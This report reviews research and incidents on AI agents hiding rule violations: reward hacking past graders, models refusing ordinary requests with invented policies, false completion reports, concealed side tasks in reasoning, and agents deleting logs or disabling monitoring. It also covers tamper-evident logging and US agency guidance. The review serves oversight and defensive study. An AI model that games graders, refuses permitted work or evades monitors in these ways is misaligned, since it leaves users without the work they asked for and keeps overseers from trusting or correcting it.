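The researchers trained the most effective probe on the environment's own cheats. They let three runs cheat without a grader, trained a probe on the answers, and repeated those runs with the probe in place. Cheating never took over and the activations didn't shift. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs that used the data in a new order, but in those runs the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. Most developers probably couldn't afford to repeat every training run this way.

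Easier problems reduced cheating whether or not a grader was present. Without a grader, cheating took over in 60% of runs on a training set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, compared with all runs on a set where it initially solved 20%. It also began about 70 updates later on average on the easier set. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, so the easier problems reduced cheating rather than just delaying it. This fits the earlier calculation that an agent gains most from hiding violations on tasks it can rarely complete honestly, and it supports OpenAI's emphasis on broken tasks.

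Wong and colleagues then combined several of these changes in the other two environments. They used easier problems and graders that flagged more readily, and either chose a stronger judge or dropped the answers that the probe flagged. In medical chat, where the original probe had not reduced cheating, the combined changes reduced it by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by at most 1.2 points.

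In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced cheating by 86 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. With the improved judge, 32% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct on average, up from 11% without a grader but below the 49% achieved when the loophole was absent.

The researchers measured cheating separately, so these figures show that better penalties can remove a behaviour and not just hide it. However, neither environment involves a rule about how to do the work. Coding comes closest, but the paper doesn't report the full combination for it.

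### Outputs that also fooled stronger judges

A more capable judge helps less if the model finds a weakness that other judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to ordinary requests. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others were first trained on examples of the stronger model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained other models to earn high scores from each judge and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results.

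On a fixed set of answers, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree. But in training, models learned to earn nearly perfect scores from non-reasoning judges while gpt-oss-120b rated the models' answers lower and lower. Giving one of these judges a list of criteria for each request improved its agreement with gpt-oss-120b but didn't stop this. Models trained against reasoning judges received higher scores from gpt-oss-120b too, and judges that reasoned at greater length produced higher-scoring models.

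But the high scores came from useless answers. When a user asked one of these models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, for an essay on personal habits, it refused, citing an invented policy that forbade exactly that request, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect this strategy after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

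The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a separate benchmark by comparing answers in pairs. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The models trained from two other starting points did not do as well on that benchmark.

The small reasoning judges may have learned the stronger model's blind spots along with its reasoning. Consistent with this, when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, models trained against those judges earned high scores only from the judge used in their training. If a grader and the model that checks it share weaknesses, a developer could see both scores rise while the work gets worse.

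The invented policies suggest that rewarding agents for stopping safely could also teach them to make up reasons for not doing a task, if the grader believes those reasons. The model in this study was not hiding a broken rule, and its judges could only read what it wrote. A developer who rewards agents for stopping can check the reasons they give, for example by looking for a file that an agent reports as missing.

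In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) propose a way to interrupt this process. They train a model against a substitute for expert judgment, stop when the model begins to over-optimise it, collect new feedback from experts and update the substitute. Applied to hidden violations, the method would depend on experts noticing violations the grader had missed.

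### Penalising the step that broke the rule

When a grader penalises a whole trajectory, training discourages its harmless steps along with the violation. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, estimate how much blame each step deserves from labels that say only whether a trajectory, or the part of it up to some point, contains a violation. Their model reads the steps in order and gives each one a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors gives the estimated probability that no violation has occurred:

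$$P(\text{no violation}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T.$$

A step with a factor near 1 adds almost no evidence of a violation, while a step with a small factor is a likely cause. Each step's penalty is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is its factor. For the billing agent, suppose this estimated probability is 0.96 after step 139 and 0.12 after step 140, where the agent edits the tests. Step 140 then has a factor of 0.125 and a penalty of about 2.1, while most other steps have penalties near 0. The model learns the factors by fitting the labels, so steps that occur mainly in rejected trajectories receive most of the penalty.

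Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk within a safety limit. The method had no access to the limit or the quantity it restricted. For the eight tasks in the paper's main results, the trained controllers stayed within the limit on average. Training them took about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task. A simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000, and its controllers often exceeded the limit. The estimated blame usually peaked near the step where a trajectory first crossed the limit.

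For language-model agents, a penalty of this kind could target the edit to the tests without penalising the honest work around it. But it would reproduce the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts trajectories in which the agent describes the edit as tidying up, disguised edits will receive little blame because they appear in many accepted trajectories. Low and colleagues report that their method tolerates noisy labels, but the coding experiments suggest that systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

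The method also assumes that nothing can undo a violation. This suits a crashed robot and arguably a broken rule, but it means an agent that restores the tests and reports what it did gets no credit for either. A developer who wants agents to admit violations would have to reward that separately.

### From short answers to long tasks

Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may evade graders in more sophisticated ways and that real cheats are likely to be more varied than theirs. Other features of their experiment also suggest that the results understate the risk for agents on long tasks. Their first judge had nearly 60 times as many parameters as the model it graded, and it read only one short answer at a time. The model had no tools and no log to alter, so it could hide a cheat only by disguising it or making false claims about it. An agent that works for hundreds of steps has more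 ways to hide a violation, and it may be able to work out what the grader checks, as the agents in the July incident tried to do.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Each coding run produced about 100,000 answers, all with the same loophole available, so training had many chances to find and reinforce a way past the grader. Attempts at long tasks take far more compute, and the opportunities to cheat vary from task to task. A more capable agent can also complete more of its tasks honestly, which should reduce cheating if the result for easier problems holds. Finally, the coding prompt never forbade the model to replace the tests, and an agent may be less willing to break an explicit rule.

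The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would hide violations on long tasks. The finding most likely to carry over is that a grader's accuracy before training poorly predicts its accuracy once an agent has trained against it. This finding depends only on the grader making systematic errors and the agent sometimes acting in ways that trigger them.

Developers could test this by auditing a random sample of trajectories throughout training, using evidence that the grader doesn't receive, such as a comparison of the files before and after each run. If the audits find fewer violations as the grader's flags decline, the penalty is working. If the flags decline but the audits keep finding violations at the old rate, the agents are learning to get past the grader.

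## How well can judges find a hidden violation in a complete record?

Audits like these depend on a human or automated judge recognising a violation when it has the evidence. Even with an accurate and complete record, the judge has to find one step among dozens or hundreds and notice that it broke a rule. Four benchmarks from 2026 test parts of this ability, but none includes violations that an agent deliberately hid. Researchers either planted the violations or found them in ordinary runs that nobody had checked.

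Hidden violations should be harder to find, because the agent has disguised the step or explained it away. But a cover-up takes extra steps, and a complete record contains those too. The benchmark figures are therefore a guide to the judges' basic competence, not a measure of how many hidden violations they would catch.

### Skipped checks and invented promises

In the support-desk experiment, Mohammadi also tested judges that read every step, not just the reply to the customer. Of the 400 runs, 100 were correct and 300 had a single planted fault, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. One judge, an open model with 14 billion parameters, received the written procedure and was told to check each step against it. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as refunds issued without the required eligibility check, and none of the 100 correct runs.

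The grader's instructions also affected what it caught. When Mohammadi gave the model every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, it still caught all 100 improper refunds, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. A grader can therefore have the whole record and still miss a violation because its criteria don't cover it.

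The step-checking judge did badly on false statements. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented sentences to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that no tool call had touched. The judge caught 9 of these. It caught all 8 replies that contained an invented apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that contained one of the other three sentences. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. This result is worrying because a false closing report is one of the main ways to hide a violation, but it rests on four sentences and one fairly small model.

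A judge can also look good by flagging everything. A model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged all 100 correct runs too. Mohammadi therefore compares faulty runs with the correct runs they came from:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

On faults that left the reply unchanged, the larger model scored 1 and the smaller one about 0.

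Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Mohammadi had the larger model handle 60 cases itself, and an automatic check found 13 bad runs, all stopped too early. As a judge, the same model flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with a message that sounded as if the case had been resolved.

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge runs by three leading models on simulated airline and retail tasks, without planting any violations. Their estimate that 27–78% of successes were corrupt comes from those judgments. The researchers then reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124. Most of these flags were therefore correct, but checking only flagged runs can't reveal how many violations GPT-5 missed.

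Some of those runs resemble hiding. GPT-5, which was also one of the agents, repeatedly promised customers an action but never made the tool call for it. A careless agent would do the same, and the study did not test for motive.

### Finding the step in a long record

Detecting that a run contains a violation is easier than identifying the step where it occurs. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested both on trajectories averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks or misleads the agent in these runs. It makes its own mistakes, such as sending a bank transfer without confirming the recipient. Of the 596 trajectories, 536 are synthetic and 60 reconstruct patterns from real office work.

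The main results cover the synthetic trajectories. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the trajectory is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Also name the type of failure, from five | 45.9 | 81.6 |
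| Also name the type of failure, from twelve | 36.1 | 73.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the last task, scoring 36.7. The human reviewers had trained alongside the annotators who labelled the data, so other reviewers might agree with the labels less often.

Even the detection score of 80 implies that Sonnet flagged 33 of the 136 safe trajectories, a false positive rate of 24%, along with 350 of the 400 unsafe ones.

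A monitor that has to stop an agent in time must judge an incomplete record. When the record ended right after the first risky action, Sonnet flagged only 161 of 400 unsafe runs and 26 of 400 safe ones. The lower false positive rate suggests that part of the drop came from a greater reluctance to flag anything. But accuracy was only 67%, where guessing would score 50%, presumably because the missing later steps contain the consequences that make a violation obvious.

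Plan-RewardBench, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, instead tests whether a judge of planning agents can pick the better of two trajectories for the same task. About 70% of the trajectories come from ordinary runs. The researchers made the rest by adding errors, some subtle enough that the run still looks plausible. These subtle errors are the closest any of the four benchmarks comes to disguise, but the agents were not trying to fool anyone.

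The best judge averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word on average). It fell sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing.

Judges often failed to mark down an agent that completed a series of harmless steps and then broke a safety rule. This mistake would help an agent that buries a violation among harmless edits. General-purpose models chose correctly in 41–85% of the safety comparisons, but these scores are rough because there were only 51 comparisons.

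### Reading the agent's reasoning

A complete record may include the agent's chain of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a chain of thought may contain things that training discourages in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. But *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can also mislead a judge about what the agent did.

Agents' reasoning should be most useful to judges when agents write their plans openly, as they did before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, but its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI also says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

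That judgment was made in hindsight about a single incident, and we can't tell from it how many innocent runs the monitor would have flagged in the meantime. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

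In the same incident, agents also hid things on their own initiative, and METR's classifiers missed some of the tampering even though they had the agents' reasoning. METR thinks this was mainly because the tampering was complex and took place in background processes, which the classifiers had trouble following. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the activity, so this wasn't a pure test of complete records. Without a full list of the tampered transcripts, nobody can calculate what share the classifiers caught.

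OpenAI's claim and METR's finding are compatible because an early alarm requires only one clear sign somewhere in an incident involving hundreds of agents, while counting the tampered transcripts means judging each one correctly.

An agent that could keep its plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch. To study this, Yong, Arnav and colleagues built a model with unusual control over what it writes in its reasoning (*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, 2026). They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on solutions to 15,000 maths problems. GPT-5.5 had rewritten the reasoning in these solutions in the voices of different characters, and none of the examples involved evading a monitor.

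The researchers then gave the model a main task together with a covert side task. GPT-5.5 acted as the monitor and read the instructions for the main task and the model's reasoning. Their score multiplies the share of completed side tasks that the monitor caught by the share of innocent runs that it correctly passed. Because they aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, dividing the score by 0.95 gives a rough catch rate:

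| Model | Score | Approximate share of side tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 99% |
| Specially trained | 0.68 | 72% |
| Specially trained and told to hide its reasoning | 0.22 | 23% |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.68 is the more surprising result, because nobody had told the model to hide its reasoning or rewarded it for doing so. Even so, the model often completed the side task without mentioning that task in its reasoning. Telling the original model to hide its reasoning made that reasoning only slightly less revealing, because the model had little control over what it wrote. Yong and colleagues argue that recent model releases from OpenAI and Anthropic make greater control a realistic concern.

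Hiding was harder when the side task required written reasoning. The specially trained model scored 0.16 below the original on physics questions it could answer without written reasoning, and 0.07 below on questions it needed to reason through. This protection may weaken. Yong and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year.

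Longer agent tasks were also easier to monitor. The researchers gave a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, the same training and tested it in simulated work environments. When the model was not told to hide, its score approached 1 on the longer trajectories. Telling it to hide lowered the score mainly on short ones.

This seems to conflict with Plan-RewardBench, where long records confused the judges. But those judges had to compare two whole trajectories, while a single slip in the reasoning can expose a side task. If each step had an independent 5% chance of revealing the side task, a 10-step run would reveal it 40% of the time and a 50-step run 92% of the time. False alarms also build up with length. A judge that wrongly flags one innocent step in 1,000 would flag about 5% of innocent 50-step runs.

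These scores measure how much the reasoning alone reveals. In one task, the specially trained Kimi model used a tool call to set up the secret deletion of emails, while its reasoning discussed only the main task. A judge that also read the tool calls would have had direct evidence of this. Yong and colleagues recovered much of the lost information by instructing the model to state any hidden objective. On one test, this made its reasoning more revealing than the original model's. But an agent that hides violations on its own initiative may not follow the instruction.

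### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if hidden violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of trajectories hide a violation, and that a judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 trajectories, it flags 80 of the 100 that hide something and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%.$$

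If 27% of trajectories hid a violation, 86% of the same judge's flags would be right. A high share of violations also helped the judge in Cao and colleagues' study. On GPT-5's airline runs, where about 27% of successes looked corrupt, 30 of its 32 flags were right. The 2 wrong flags came from about 90 sound successes, a false positive rate of roughly 2%. If only 1% of successes had been corrupt, at most 31% of its flags would have been right at that rate, even if it had caught every corrupt one. At the same 1% share, a judge with Sonnet's error rates on HINTBench would be right in fewer than 4% of its flags.

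In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting misbehaviour in one trajectory is different from raising useful alarms across millions. Over a million trajectories, the judge in the example would raise 49,500 false alarms and 8,000 correct ones. But the developer could set a stricter threshold, and if the judge then caught only 40% of hidden violations but wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent trajectories, 80% of its flags would be right. That might be enough to expose a large incident involving hundreds of agents, though the judge would miss most isolated violations.

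The rarity of hidden violations matters less for the incentive a grader creates in training. At the original error rates, six of every seven penalties would fall on innocent attempts, which makes the training signal noisier. But the grader still penalizes 80% of attempts that hide a violation and 5% of innocent ones, however rare hiding is.

### What a second check adds

A second judge can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Suppose it has the same error rates and a trajectory counts as a violation only if both judges flag it. The second judge then confirms 80% of the 80 correct flags but only 5% of the 495 false ones.

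Now suppose that much the same things mislead both judges. The second still catches 80% of hidden violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent trajectories overall, but it agrees with 95% of the first judge's correct flags and 60% of its false ones. The 60% and 95% are invented to show the effect:

| Rule | Hidden violations flagged, of 100 | Innocent trajectories flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right |
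|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Both must flag, correlated errors | 76 | 297 | 20% |
| Either can flag, independent errors | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Either can flag, correlated errors | 84 | 693 | 11% |

With independent errors, a developer can choose between far fewer false alarms and far fewer misses. Correlated errors take away most of both benefits.

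Asking the same model again is unlikely to give an independent verdict. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter judge, which tripled the running time without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge didn't flag the promise in any of its three verdicts. In the single-verdict test, whether the judge caught the promise had depended almost entirely on which sentence the agent added, and more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time it reads a particular sentence. Different models may also share weaknesses, and training an agent against one judge can make its violations harder for other judges to catch.

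A check that works differently has a better chance. Mohammadi's rule-checking program caught every planted fault of four types but missed all the repeated order lookups and all the invented promises. The step-checking judge caught every repeated lookup, so using both would catch those. A stricter rule in the program would also have caught the lookups, but it flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original program had passed.

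The invented promises would still get past the program and, in most cases, the judge. A separate check could compare each claim in the reply with the tool calls, but Mohammadi did not test one.

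## Can the record be kept out of the agent's reach?

Comparing an agent's claims with its tool calls works only if the record of those calls is accurate. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by METR, argues that a record is useful against an uncooperative agent only if the agent can't subvert it. On this view, reviewers should first check who can write to a piece of evidence. Rein recommends that developers treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning, as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display this output as security-critical infrastructure.

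This is partly a warning about the future, because Rein thinks that current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

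### Four sources of evidence

A developer who suspects the billing agent of editing the tests could look in four places:

| Source | Who controls it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the agent's workspace, such as notes and local logs | Usually the agent, which can write to them | Anything the agent removed or never wrote down |
| Transcript kept by the software that runs the agent | The developer or software vendor, if the agent can't reach it | Whether an output was genuine, or what a launched program did internally |
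| Logs of outside services | The company that runs the service | What the agent did elsewhere, or why |
| Final state of the environment | The agent changes it, but the developer can inspect it from outside | How the agent got there, or changes it later reversed |

Files in an agent's workspace are the weakest evidence that it followed the rules, because the agent could have written them to look that way. They are better evidence of a violation, since an agent has little reason to fake signs that it broke the rules. A local log that shows edits to the tests is therefore more trustworthy than one that shows no such edits.

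The transcript is safer only if the software produces and stores it where the agent can't reach it. A gateway between the model and the software that carries out its tool calls can do this by recording each request and result as it passes. Origin explains that such gateways are hard to maintain because agents use varying protocols and change quickly. Vendors including Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun building logging into the agent software. These logs contain much of the same information and often more detail, but the program that writes them may run on the same machine as the agent's commands.

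If the agent can edit such a log, training could reward it for doing so even when it has no violation to hide. Developers may prefer short, cheap runs, and if they measure length from the log, the agent can score better by trimming it. Trimming the log would also make any violation harder to find.

An agent normally can't edit the logs that outside services keep, but it may be able to delete what other users see. Defense One (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then posed as an independent developer and endorsed the code from a second account. When a reviewer flagged the code, the agent erased the evidence of its submission and the reviewer's comments. The hosting service may still have had a record in its internal logs, but someone reading the project's page would not have seen it. AISI found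 unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of its 122 tests.

Services also don't keep logs forever. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at Mitiga, says a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. A service that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none left to check from either incident.

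The system's final state can contradict an agent's report even when no log survives. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email nuked its own mail client and called it fixed* reports that in several case studies, researchers found that the system's state didn't match what agents said they had done. For the billing agent, comparing the test files with copies made before the run would expose the edits, unless the agent had restored the files first.

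### Records that disappeared from outside services

On October 1, 2026, the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security published an analysis of OpenAI agents that targeted government and other public websites between March and September. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the agents collected data from 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They set up private accounts on a service that scans websites for malware, used it to download data, then deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* adds that the private accounts concealed the agents' searches. The agents also created temporary email inboxes, including one that would delete itself after 48 hours.

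Asymmetric said it could not establish whether the agents meant to hide anything. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson said they might have been deliberately covering their tracks, but the constraints of a test exercise could also explain what they did. Many of the incidents appear to have begun with innocent tasks, such as gathering health statistics. An agent with no email address may need a temporary inbox to register for a service, and a private account may be the only kind the service offers. Deleting a log is harder to explain as part of the task, but investigators would still need to know whether the agent chose to delete it or the service removed it automatically.

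OpenAI told AFP that most of the activity reviewed so far involved routine research, and that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. This helps explain why the agents visited the sites, but not why records disappeared. OpenAI's transcripts could be more useful if it kept them and the agents couldn't alter them. They might show whether an agent had a public option and what reason it gave for choosing the private one.

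### How a log can expose a deleted entry

Developers can't always prevent an agent from reaching a log, but they can make changes to it detectable. A tamper-evident log does this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character changes it. With a good function, it is impractical to construct another text with the same fingerprint.

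The logging program follows these steps for each new entry:

1. It writes down what happened and adds the fingerprint of the entry before.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the whole new entry, including the fingerprint it has just added.
3. It sends the new fingerprint to a separate machine that the agent can't write to.

If $m_i$ is the text of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the entry's fingerprint is

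$$h_i = H(m_i, h_{i-1}).$$

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose the billing agent's log has three entries. The fingerprints here are invented, and real ones are much longer:

| Entry | What it records | Previous fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the tests: 38 of 40 passed | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Changed two expected results in a test file | 7c1e | a94b |
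| 3 | Ran the tests: 40 of 40 passed | a94b | 3f60 |

The separate machine holds the fingerprint 3f60. If the agent deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains entry 2's fingerprint, a94b, but the entry before it is now entry 1, whose fingerprint is 7c1e. An investigator who recalculates the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

The copy on the separate machine matters because someone who can rewrite the whole log can also make its entries consistent with each other. If they changed entry 3 to contain 7c1e, its own fingerprint would change, perhaps to d208, and would no longer match the 3f60 stored on the separate machine. The copy also exposes a missing final entry. Without entry 3, the other two entries are still consistent, but the log ends at a94b instead of 3f60.

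Each fingerprint protects only the log entries written before it was sent, so sending fingerprints more often leaves fewer entries exposed. If the program sends one only after every hundredth entry, somebody could rewrite up to 99 recent entries and the log would still match the last fingerprint sent. The separate machine should also keep old fingerprints when new ones arrive, since an agent that could replace them could make an altered log look intact.

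The mismatch shows that something is missing, but nobody can reconstruct the missing entry from its fingerprint. In the example, the investigator can still confirm that entry 3 is genuine, because it matches 3f60. Entry 1 can't be checked without entry 2, which connects it to the rest of the chain. If a backup of entry 2 is found, its fingerprint will show whether it is authentic.

### What an intact log can miss

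A tamper-evident log can reveal that an entry was changed after it was recorded, but not that it was false to begin with. If an agent falsifies a tool output before the logging program receives it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, every fingerprint in the log will still match.

An intact log may also be missing a violation because the system never recorded it. Some logging systems save only a sample of events to reduce costs. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry can and cannot tell you about your AI agents* gives the example of Dapper, a Google system that recorded one trace in 1,024. That rate is enough to find a recurring slowdown but would almost certainly miss a single forbidden action.

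Gaps in monitoring have a similar effect, because nobody checks the unmonitored actions even if they are logged. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR tested OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot exercise. METR estimated that the system could monitor only about 75–94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. It also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this.

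Agents at OpenAI have launched workloads with monitoring switched off. Help Net Security reports that the company now plans to require a documented case that each category of workload is adequately monitored, and to automatically shut down workloads that don't meet that requirement.

A complete and accurate log isn't enough to expose a disguised violation, because a judge still has to recognise that the logged step broke the rule.

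### Comparing independent records

A second record can expose a false or missing entry if the agent can't control both. Suppose an investigator has the billing agent's transcript and one other source for each of three violations:

| Violation | Transcript | Independent record | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the published fix, with no entry | 12 network requests | Gateway log with 13 requests | Yes, one request has no entry |
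| Falsifies the test results | 40 of 40 tests passed | 38 of 40 pass when the developer reruns them | Yes |
| Edits the tests and calls it tidying up | An edit to a test file | The same edit, found by comparing files | No |

In the third case, both records are right about what changed, so comparing them doesn't help unless the judge also knows that the change was forbidden.

Two records are independent only if no single failure or act of tampering can affect both. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of altering the transcript and a 10% chance of altering the gateway's log. If the two are independent, it alters both 1% of the time. But if the same stolen password gives access to both, it can alter both 10% of the time, and the second record adds no protection. Even without tampering with either record, an agent can make both wrong by falsifying an output before the gateway receives it. Rerunning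 the tests avoids this problem because it produces new evidence.

The investigator also has to match entries for the same action, which requires reliable timestamps or shared IDs. The LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives than their...* says the transcripts from the July incident had no timestamps for individual actions. METR developed a method to estimate them and checked it against 20 timestamps that OpenAI had retrieved. The estimated times may be enough to reconstruct the broad course of events, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether two records describe the same command.

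The post also raises a question about who could write to the agents' message board. METR's copy dated from July 20 and included entries up to July 19. By then, according to an OpenAI talk, agents had gained administrator permissions on a cluster running the type of software repository that hosted the board. METR had no transcripts from that period to compare with the copy. This makes the last entries harder to trust, though it doesn't show that anyone altered the board.

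Ordinary software faults will also cause some mismatches in honest runs. For example, a program may retry a failed request, and the gateway will count two requests where the transcript has one. If such faults affected one action in 1,000, about 18% of honest runs with 200 actions would contain at least one mismatch. A developer who penalised every mismatch in training would therefore penalise many honest runs.

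### What US agencies recommend

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. An executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

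Under the practices, developers should limit agents' network access to an approved list and route any access the agents need through a monitored gateway. The gateway would provide the independent network record in the example above, but it can't detect an edit made entirely on the agent's machine. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should assume when designing controls that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.

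The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. They should check that monitoring and logging work before restarting agents. They should have both people and AI systems test the monitors for weaknesses. Under such a shutdown policy, a silenced alert in the October episodes at OpenAI would have been a reason to stop the agent, whatever its motive.

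The document also calls for tamper-resistant logs, reliable timestamps and monitors that agents can't access, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an analysis sponsored by a security vendor. The document also asks developers to record actions that the system refused. These records matter because a blocked attempt may leave no sign in the final state. If a permission system stopped the billing agent from opening the test files and the agent later changed them through a helper program, the recorded refusal would suggest that the agent knew the edit was forbidden.

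The Mitiga executive criticises the practices for leaving out the identity systems that issue an agent's credentials and record where it uses them. The practices name four places to monitor, which are the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism fits the case for independent records. A developer may control all four places, while the organisation whose systems an agent enters can keep a log that neither the agent nor its developer writes.

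NIST's separate design principles for agent identity, published on October 27, come closer to this. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they treat each agent as having its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and call for a tamper-evident trail of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten principles.
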